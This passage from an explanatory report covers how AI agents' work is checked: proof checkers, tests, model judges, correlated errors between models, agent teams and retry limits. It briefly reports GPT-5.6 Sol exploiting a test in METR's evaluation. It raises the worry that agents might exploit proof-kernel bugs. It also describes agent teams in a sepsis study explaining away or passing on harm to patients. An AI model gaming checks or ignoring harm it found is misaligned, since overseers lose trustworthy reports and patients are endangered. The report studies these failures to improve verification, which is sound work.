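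Checking and correcting has a larger effect on longer tasks, whether it helps or harms. Over 50 steps, it raises the weaker model's success rate from 8% to 12% but lowers the stronger model's from 61% to 44%.

These figures assume that steps are independent and that the four rates are the same for both models, which is unlikely. A stronger model may repair more of its errors and be better at ignoring false alarms, but its remaining errors may be harder to catch. The formula also counts an error as a failure if the checker catches it but the agent can't repair it. Blocking a wrong refund is still valuable even if the agent never finds the right one.

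### What a checker can compare the work with

A checker needs some source of truth, and this limits which errors it can catch.

| Source of truth | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Each step of a proof follows from earlier ones | The statement proved is not the one intended |
| Recalculation | What the formulas produce | A formula that correctly calculates the wrong thing |
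| Tests | The program behaves as expected in the tested cases | Other cases, and requirements that nobody wrote a test for |
| Fresh read of the environment | What a record contains now | A wrong record, or a relevant fact stored elsewhere |

Some tasks have no outside source of truth, so developers ask a model to judge the work, which raises problems of its own.

### How people checked the Riemann proof

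Proof checkers are the strictest verifiers in common use. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and its kernel, a small program, confirms that every step of a proof is valid. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. It came as 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, but Lean's users certified it as correct the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they established:

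1. The statement is right. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a version of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found an exact match.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

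In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled without errors and that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

People used several checkers because a proof checker is software and can have bugs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, its proof checker. Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that its checking method never accepts a false proof, provided that the set theory behind it is consistent. A bug in con-leche's compiler could still cause a mistake, so there is also a version written in Rust, which has its own compiler. Separate implementations make it much less likely that two checkers share a bug and accept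 the same false proof.

Larger AI-written proofs also raised the worry that an agent might exploit a bug in the kernel instead of finding a real proof. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has not seen an agent try this unless asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A Lean version can look right but let a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false.

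Lean accepts the false version as a statement but would reject any attempt to prove it, so someone would probably notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author wrote that *some* positive whole numbers fail to satisfy the equation, Lean would accept a one-line proof using 1, 1 and 1, which would be valid but wouldn't prove Fermat's theorem.

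People therefore still have to read the statement, which can be a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already had a vetted statement of it. A proposed Lean statement of another famous problem, the Hodge conjecture, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib.

A formal proof may not cover a paper's main theorem, as a large release by OpenAI shows. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

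OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer write in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they call normal for mathematics at this level.

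None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. Lean would have rejected the faulty step if code had covered it, so checking could have prevented this error. But the withdrawals are poor evidence of how much more often unchecked papers are wrong. All three resulted from one mistake, and more than half of the papers had no code, so a single mistake was likely to occur in a paper without code even if checking made no difference.

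### A good checker doesn't make the agent succeed

A checker can be almost perfect even if the agent it checks is far more capable. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example from computer science. An agent claims that two networks have different structures. The checker secretly picks one network, shuffles the labels on its points and asks the agent which one it picked. A capable agent can always answer correctly if the structures differ, but it can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing correctly 23 times in a row is about one in eight million.

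Agents often failed to satisfy checkers of this kind. Shu and colleagues gave them 100 tasks that end with a program accepting or rejecting a proof. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 on average, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41. On the 40 tasks that required several rounds of questions, Sol found the right method but failed in eight cases, and Terra did so in seven. Some failures occurred because the agent mishandled the exchange with the checker or the available tools. A strict checker prevents an agent from delivering a false proof, but the agent must still repair its work to finish the task.

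### Code that runs but solves the wrong problem

Most software has no proof of correctness, so developers rely on tests. The simplest test is whether the program runs without an error message. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Opt-Verifier* that a program can pass this test and still be wrong. They study models that turn a written problem, such as how much water a network of pipes can carry, into equations for a program to solve. GPT-4o mini left out the rule that the water flowing into an intermediate reservoir must equal the water flowing out. Without that rule, the program solved a different problem, but it still ran and returned an answer.

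When the researchers asked the model to name the type of problem, it identified a maximum flow problem and could then state the missing rule. Their system therefore works out the expected structure from the problem description, translates the finished equations back into the same form and compares the two. It also checks the answer for absurdities, such as more water leaving a reservoir than entering it.

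The full system solved 64% of problems across five benchmarks, compared with 51% for an earlier system, OptiMUS, and 33% for the model with a standard prompt. The checks account for only part of this gain, because the system also gives the model the expected structure before it writes the equations.

Tests written for the task are stricter, but they cover only the cases their author thought of. An agent can also pass by exploiting the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation.

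### How much a loop added to a business agent

Dastidar measured the parts of a loop separately in Leni, an AI business analyst sold by the company he founded and runs. The main experiment used 400 spreadsheet tasks from SpreadsheetBench Verified, which marks a task as failed if any cell in the answer is wrong.

Claude Opus 4.6 edited each spreadsheet. The office program LibreOffice then recalculated the formulas, and a small model trained for this check compared the new values with the request. If the small model flagged a problem, Opus tried to fix it, for at most two rounds.

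| Setup | Success rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a minimal prompt | 80.25% | |
| With Leni's prompts and harness, but no recalculation loop | 89.75% | +9.5 points |
| With the recalculation loop | 91.25% | +1.5 points |

The loop therefore accounted for 1.5 of the 11 points. The other 9.5 are less certain because the first score came from a public leaderboard rather than Leni's own tests. The second setup already asked the model to validate its own work, so the 1.5 points measure only the benefit of adding an outside check.

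The loop ran on 397 tasks, and 40 of the spreadsheets contained errors. The checker flagged eight of these, a catch rate of 0.20. The agent repaired six of the eight, a fix rate of 0.75. Those six repairs account for the whole gain of 1.5 points.

There were no false alarms among the 357 correct spreadsheets, which suggests that the true false-alarm rate is below about 1%. Even if the rate was 1% and the agent broke correct work after every false alarm, the loop would have lost only about 0.9 points. The loop therefore very probably helped, even though it missed four in five errors.

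Better detection would probably help more than better repair. If the checker had caught all 40 errors and the fix rate had stayed the same, the agent would have repaired 24 more, adding 6 points. Repairing the two errors that were caught but not fixed would have added only 0.5 points. Dastidar has not yet established why the checker missed 32 of the 40. If the agent misunderstood the request in many of those cases, recalculation would not have exposed the problem, because the formulas would have worked as written.

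The exact rates may be unreliable. Dastidar also reports that the agent changed its work in the first round on 26 tasks, which then went through a second, and this is hard to reconcile with only eight flags. He considers differences of less than about three points between runs too small to interpret.

In another test, Opus replaced the small checker and compared the values itself, and the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar suggests that a model tends to rationalise what it has just written. But the small checker was trained specifically to compare spreadsheet values, which could also explain its advantage. Testing a different general-purpose model as the checker would help separate the two explanations. Each version also ran only once, so the difference of four tasks could be due to chance.

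According to the formula, a loop should make a larger relative difference on longer tasks. Leni's results don't support this so far. On GAIA, whose questions require long chains of tool calls, the loop added about 1 point to an estimated 74%. Dastidar earlier thought the gain on GAIA was larger, but Leni's first GAIA score had mixed single attempts with the best of several. He now considers the prediction untested.

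### Looking for evidence that an action is wrong

An agent can also check an action against its environment before carrying it out. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents tend to look for evidence that an action is right when they should look for evidence that it is wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent checks the amount of the bill and the names on the invitation, and both are correct. But one guest had cancelled by message, and the agent would find that message only if it considered how the list might be wrong.

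Their system, BlackSwan, interrupts every action that would change something. For the dinner bill, it might work like this:

1. **Expect.** The model states what the action should achieve: everyone who attended gets a request for an equal share.
2. **Suspect.** It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, such as a guest on the list who didn't come. It has to link each suspicion to a part of the code it is about to run, and it can't look anything up yet.
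3. **Test.** It investigates each suspicion using earlier results or new searches that change nothing. Here it searches the messages and finds the cancellation.
4. **Decide.** If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the action doesn't run, and the agent drafts a new one. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

Oh and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated applications. They compared BlackSwan with ReAct, which carries out every action immediately, and ACCORD, which looks for evidence that the conditions for an action hold. All three agents used the same model, Qwen3.5-27B. These are the shares of tasks that each completed:

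| Tasks | Model's reasoning mode | ReAct | ACCORD | BlackSwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (168) | On | 72.4% | 79.4% | 88.3% |
| Normal (168) | Off | 70.0% | 76.2% | 84.1% |
| Challenge (417) | On | 58.4% | 63.5% | 84.7% |
| Challenge (417) | Off | 48.0% | 55.0% | 81.5% |

BlackSwan did better with reasoning off than either of the other systems did with it on, so extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ACCORD, because the researchers had to rebuild it from its published description. ACCORD's developers reported 69.8% on the challenge tasks with reasoning on. With reasoning off, ACCORD also improved from about 55% to 69% when the prompt contained three worked examples instead of one, while BlackSwan's results hardly changed. When each system has favourable conditions, BlackSwan's advantage is still large, but closer to 12 or 15 points than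 to 26.

A further experiment varied two parts of the design on the challenge tasks, with reasoning off:

| | Concerns fixed before looking for evidence | Concerns formed while looking |
|---|---|---|
| Asking how the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Asking what the action requires | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking an agent how an action could be wrong made almost no difference unless the agent wrote down its suspicions before investigating them. Oh et al. suggest that a model that raises and investigates concerns at the same time tends to pick concerns it expects to dismiss easily.

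BlackSwan rejected 54% of the actions it checked, compared with 8% for ACCORD. At that rate, BlackSwan must have rejected some sound actions, but these false alarms do little damage because the action hasn't run yet and the agent writes the new version with more evidence than it had before. In the formula's terms, a high false-alarm rate is tolerable if the breakage rate is low.

ACCORD reduced the share of normal tasks that Qwen3-4B, a very small model, completed from 23% with ReAct to 15%. This is consistent with the worked example, in which a checker helps the weaker model, because that example held the checker's quality fixed. Here the small model did its own checking, so a weaker agent also meant a weaker checker. BlackSwan raised the same model's completion rate to 42%.

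BlackSwan's extra checks add to its cost. On three of the four models tested, it completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many challenge tasks as ReAct, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost.

### Actions the agent never proposes

A checker that reviews only proposed actions has nothing to review when the agent omits one, so its catch rate for omissions is close to zero. Zhao, Pandey and Misra found the same weakness when scoring individual tool calls. If half of an agent's errors are omissions and the checker catches half of the others, its overall catch rate is 0.25.

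Missing actions were the most common error for every agent on AppWorld. On the challenge tasks, BlackSwan left 16 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 25 for ACCORD. This is a 35% reduction, even though a missing action leaves BlackSwan with no proposed action to check.

One reason may be that the agent has to propose declaring a task finished as an action, so checking that action can catch missing work. BlackSwan rejected it at least once in 21% of the tasks it eventually failed and 3% of those it completed. ACCORD did so in 2% and 4%, so its rejections did not indicate whether the work was complete. These figures understate how useful BlackSwan's final check was, because tasks that succeeded thanks to a rejection count as completed.

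BlackSwan also looked in more places. In 53% of ACCORD's failures, none of its checks had read anything from the application where the error occurred, compared with 11% of BlackSwan's. An agent that searches the messages to test a suspicion about one payment may find another payment it had forgotten.

Checking the finished work against a list of required changes finds omissions more directly, as long as the omitted changes are on the list.

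## Can models check their own work or each other's?

When no test, proof checker or record can show whether work is correct, developers often ask a model to judge it. This catches some mistakes, mostly on tasks where a right answer is easy to recognise. Using a second model as the judge helps less than one might expect, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

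A Sudoku puzzle can take a lot of trial and error to solve, but checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Many tasks have no such easy check. A model checking a little-known botanist's birth year from memory needs the same knowledge it needed to give the year.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the difference with 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks. One model answered each question, and a model then judged the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers calculated how much accuracy would rise if the first model kept trying until the checker accepted an answer:

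- gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the checker accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 66 accepted answers are correct, or 82%, which is 22 points above the model's original accuracy. If the checker accepts 32 of the wrong answers instead, the gain is only 3 points.

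Gains were larger on Sudoku, logic problems and mathematics than on tests of factual or scientific knowledge. An agent's work often involves both quick and laborious checks. Comparing a refund with the charge on record takes one lookup, but confirming that the agent didn't miss another duplicate charge means searching the whole account again.

### Early results on self-correction

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues reported that models produced better output when they criticised and rewrote their own answers, a method called Self-Refine. That year, Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, in which an agent writes notes on a failed attempt and uses them in the next one. But Huang and colleagues then found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside information about whether an answer was correct.

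*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on self-correction, reports that some of the gains had depended on an answer key that told the model which answers to revise. A model with that help never changes a correct answer, so its score can't fall, but an agent at work has no answer key.

### Does a second look help newer models?

Stav and colleagues also tested five newer models. Each model answered a question and then reconsidered its answer, without tools or outside information. The table shows how often a wrong answer became right and how often a right answer became wrong, as shares of all questions. The logic task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, and the exam questions were multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

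| Model | Logic: fixed | Logic: spoiled | Exam: fixed | Exam: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on logic, 2.5 on exam) | 3.0% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

On the logic task, a model can check its answer by putting the values into the formula, and rechecking almost never turned a right answer into a wrong one. On the exam, the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected. It corrected 16% of its wrong answers but changed 27% of its right ones to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%.

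A second look also gives the model more computation. The study did not compare it with using the same extra computation for a longer first attempt, so some of the gains may come from extra reasoning rather than from checking.

### What reasoning training changed

Models trained to reason at length are better at noticing their own mistakes while they work. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", into either a user's message or the model's own unfinished answer. Fourteen open models without reasoning training, or with reasoning turned off, recovered 64.5% less often when the error was in their own answer. Reasoning models showed little or no such gap.

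The weaker models seem to have had the ability to correct errors without using it. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89%. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that models without reasoning training can recover from inserted errors. Tsui attributes the gap to training examples, which rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Training one model on 5,306 reasoning examples, many of which included corrections, reduced its gap by 76%.

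Inserted errors probably exaggerate the problem, though. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and attributed them to a user, the models caught only 4% to 11%. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

Once a reasoning model has reached an answer, further checking rarely changes it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the passages after the first answer only confirmed it. Together, the passages after the first answer made up between 17% and 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that when two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, do this late checking, they mostly repeat their earlier reasoning.

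These counts leave out any mistakes that a model corrects before it reaches a first answer. Training on examples of checking may also improve first answers. When Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions that contained more checking, accuracy rose by about 4 points, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

If a model already checks itself as it works, asking it to check again adds little. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, and neither family gained much from a separate self-check. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models used such phrases in only 1% to 2% of answers and gained more. Reasoning training also made Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

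Another possible reason is that a strong model's remaining errors are harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors on school mathematics, while a much more accurate DeepSeek model corrected 16.7%. But the difference could easily be due to chance, because the DeepSeek model answered 94% of the 500 questions correctly and so had only 30 errors to fix, of which it corrected about five.

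### Judging in a fresh conversation

Models judge their own work more leniently in the conversation where they produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for real software problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. When the models saw their patches in a new conversation, they rated a working patch above a faulty one in 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when they rated the patch in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when they rated it in the same response as the patch.

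Telling a model that it had written the patch did not by itself cause this leniency, and longer reasoning did not reliably remove it. A developer can avoid much of it by sending the work to a new conversation for review. That may not be enough for open-ended work, where Epoch's staff saw models prefer their own output to better work by people.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

Suppose an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong and repairs every error that a checker catches. If the checker independently misses 20% of errors, the error rate falls to 2%.

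Now suppose that the checker shares the misconception behind half of the agent's errors. It misses all of those errors, which occur in 5% of tasks. It also misses 20% of the other errors, which adds 1% of tasks. The error rate therefore falls only to 6%. Even if the checker caught all the other errors, the rate would still be 5%.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

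Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This doesn't show that the models share the same faulty reasoning, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and an error in the answer key could cause the same correct answer to be marked wrong for both models. But whatever the reason, a checker that reaches the same wrong answer as the model it is checking will approve it.

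Shared mistakes also affect how models grade each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models as judges of written answers, without giving them an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored 51% to the smaller Qwen's 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Across 130 models, more capable models also tended to make more similar mistakes.

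Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of any two judges on a panel of nine had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

- effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

On 5.1% of the items, all nine judges were wrong. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test.

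### Rules and a model checker in radiology

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested a model as a checker for six agents that kept hospital records. The agents prepared notes for cancer meetings, updated follow-up recommendations and recorded whether someone had passed on an urgent finding. All patients were fictional. In about half the cases, one document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, a transfer letter put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

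Each agent worked under three sets of safeguards. The first had only basic permissions and input checks. The second added 11 fixed rules, which checked, for example, that a cited report existed and was current. The third also had a model, Gemma-4-31B, compare each proposed entry with the documents before the agent could save it. If a safeguard blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could revise the action twice.

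The main measure was the share of runs with a high-severity error, meaning one that could immediately affect a patient's care.

| Safeguards | Runs with a high-severity error | Change from permissions only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | |
| With fixed rules | 16.7% | −2.8 points (−6.1 to +0.5) |
| With rules and model checker | 13.2% | −6.2 points (−9.5 to −3.0) |

Adding the model checker to the rules reduced errors by 3.5 points (interval 0.7 to 6.3). Together, the safeguards prevented about a third of the errors. These are averages over the six agents, and the effect was too small to measure reliably for any one of them.

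The choice of agent made a larger difference. With permissions as the only safeguard, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made high-severity errors in 7.3% of runs and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. Sonnet's error rate without the extra safeguards was lower than the six agents' average with them.

When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Gemma as the checker for two of the agents, errors rose by 2.1 points, with an interval from a 4.3-point fall to an 8.4-point rise. This is weak evidence against stronger checkers, because the interval includes an improvement as large as the one from adding Gemma. But Sonnet was no more precise than Gemma. It blocked 135 actions, and 28% of those blocks were justified, compared with 32% of Gemma's 240.

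One explanation is that the remaining errors looked well supported. In the cases with a misleading statement, agents opened the altered document in 83% of runs, and did so equally often whether or not they made a serious error. More than half of their serious false statements in these cases cited that document. The agents had usually found the misleading information and treated it as true, and a checker reading the same documents could make the same mistake.

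About two thirds of blocks stopped a correct action. These mistaken blocks did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed, because agents could revise and resubmit. Even a correct block did not always solve the problem. A serious error remained in 24% of the runs that had one, sometimes because the agent removed only the sentence that the checker had flagged.

### Why agents in teams checked less

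Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that splitting work among several agents can reduce checks rather than add them. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder.

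The task required a program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, and 28 had sepsis. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents put first, rather than how many plain mistakes they made.

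Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents, the most capable model tested, caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. These results were a poor guide to a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

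In the sepsis teams, agents mostly kept to their own parts. They were less likely to run the assembled program on patient data, and therefore less likely to discover that it was sending sick patients home. When they did discover it, they were less likely to fix it, and sometimes left the problem to another agent or explained it away. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders in emergencies.

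The gap averaged 24 points across all models. It shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have exaggerated the link. The link was also much less clear on the news task.

Review did not reliably close the gap, whether each coder had a separate reviewer, coders reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed their work. Reviewers were also told to consider the safety of the whole system. The results were probably weak because each reviewer could only approve one coder's part or send it back, so nobody had to make the assembled program safe. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system didn't reliably help either.

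In the best solution, the manager wrote a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe, and put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent. On the news task, teams came within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind. The safety lead restored testing and repair, while the document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the system. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams of other models may behave differently.

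### When a separate checker is worth more than a stronger one

A developer can choose a checker because it is more accurate or because its mistakes overlap less with the agent's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that allows a direct comparison. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the chance that both accept it is

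- p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the agent accepts 20% of false claims. Here are three possible checkers:

| Checker | False claims it accepts | Correlation with the agent | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations, which are averages within and across model families. In this example, halving the checker's error rate helps more than changing its family. The checker from a different family would need a correlation with the agent of about 0.15 to do as well as the more accurate checker. However, stronger models also tend to share more mistakes, and the more accurate checker would lose its advantage if its correlation with the agent rose above about 0.51.

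Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on fixed claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families gave no benefit. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair on the intended work is much more useful than choosing by family.

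Lu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for checkers from another family. Their checkers judged answers written by other models, so an answer's resemblance to the checker's own reasoning could sway the verdict. This is less likely with fixed claims. But part of the advantage may arise simply because a strong model that checks other families will often be checking weaker models, which make more errors, and probably more obvious ones.

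A separate checker is therefore better than a stronger one when the two are similarly accurate, or when the stronger one is the agent's own model judging its work in the same conversation. In Leni, the small trained checker led to more repairs than the much larger model that had done the work. A stronger model that makes far fewer errors on the task is usually the better checker, even if it comes from the agent's own model family.

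Giving the checker new evidence may help more than changing the model. A second model that reads the same misleading letter can easily make the same mistake. In the sepsis experiment, any of the agents could have found the missed cases by running the finished program on patient data, and a single agent was more likely to run this check than a team of nine.

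## Can repeated attempts by a weaker model match a stronger one?

Several attempts by a weaker model can match one attempt by a stronger model if something reliably identifies a correct attempt. A proof checker can do this almost perfectly. Software tests and model judges accept some wrong work, which limits accuracy no matter how many attempts the model makes. Voting doesn't require a verifier, but it works only when the model's most common answer is right.

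### Three ways to use extra attempts

Suppose a developer can afford ten attempts by a small model at each task. The harness can use them in three ways:

- Retrying: it checks each attempt as it arrives and delivers the first one that the verifier accepts.
- Picking: it collects all ten, has a judge score or compare them, and delivers the one that comes out best.
- Voting: it delivers the most common answer. This suits short answers, because two correct programs rarely match word for word.

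Repeated attempts don't help on a task that the model never gets right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed attempts at competition mathematics problems by Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. On average, 27% of its attempts at a problem were right. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included at least one right answer 96% of the time. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

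With thousands of attempts per problem, at least one was right on 98% of the problems, but a majority vote chose the right answer on only about 43%. Most of the difficulty was therefore in identifying a right answer among the attempts.

### Why retrying has a ceiling

Suppose a model gets a task right on 30% of its attempts. On another 10%, it produces wrong work that the verifier accepts. The verifier rejects the remaining 60%, and the model tries again with the same chances as before. Out of every 40 accepted attempts, 30 are right, so

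- ceiling = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%

More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't change the share of accepted work that is right:

| Attempts allowed | Delivers correct work | Delivers wrong work | Delivers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 23.1% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 74.5% | 24.8% | 0.6% |

A model that is right 80% of the time on a single attempt stays ahead, however often the weaker one retries. A better verifier could reverse this. If wrong work passed on only 5% of attempts, the weaker model's success rate would approach 86% with more retries, overtaking the stronger model at seven attempts. With a perfect verifier, a model that is right 30% of the time would eventually succeed on every task.

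The 75% figure assumes that the model's rates are the same on every task. Suppose that on half of the tasks the model is right 58% of the time and gets wrong work accepted 2% of the time, and that on the other half these rates are 2% and 18%. The averages are still 30% and 10%, but the ceiling is 97% on the first half and 10% on the second, which averages to 53%. Other mixtures can raise the ceiling above 75%, so a developer needs to know the rates on each kind of task.

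### The programming experiment

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes this ceiling and measures it on short programming exercises. At the time, many researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by retrying until its code passed the tests.

The exercises came from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, which supply a few tests for each exercise. Other researchers had since written much larger test sets for them. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the larger sets to decide whether accepted programs were correct. They collected at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

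The weaker the model, the higher the share of its accepted programs that failed the larger tests. For several models, that share was so high that even unlimited retries could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

One exercise asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A weak model's version also cut off the decimals, turning 2.5 into 2. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Much of the difference between models came from exercises with poor tests like these, which suggests that better tests would raise the limit on what repeated attempts can achieve, most of all for weaker models.

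### When to stop retrying

The harness can also stop early and deliver nothing, which is better than delivering a harmful mistake. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, deducted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, and ignored the cost of computation. The number of attempts with the highest average score was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined, and with a high enough penalty, it was zero.

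A limit this low may seem odd, since each attempt is independent of the last. The reason is that easy tasks usually succeed at once, so the tasks that need another attempt are mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results. It is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones. These assumptions give:

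| Attempt | Share of remaining tasks that are hard | Share of newly accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 84% |
| Second | 83% | 58% |
| Third | 97% | 42% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, because more than half of the programs accepted on the third attempt would be wrong.

The Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models could retry many more times than Llama 3.1 70B before the risk outweighed the benefit, especially when the penalty for wrong work was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The low limit on attempts also depends on wrong work being worse than no work. If both count equally as failures, as they do on most benchmarks, extra attempts never lower the expected score.

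### What later work found

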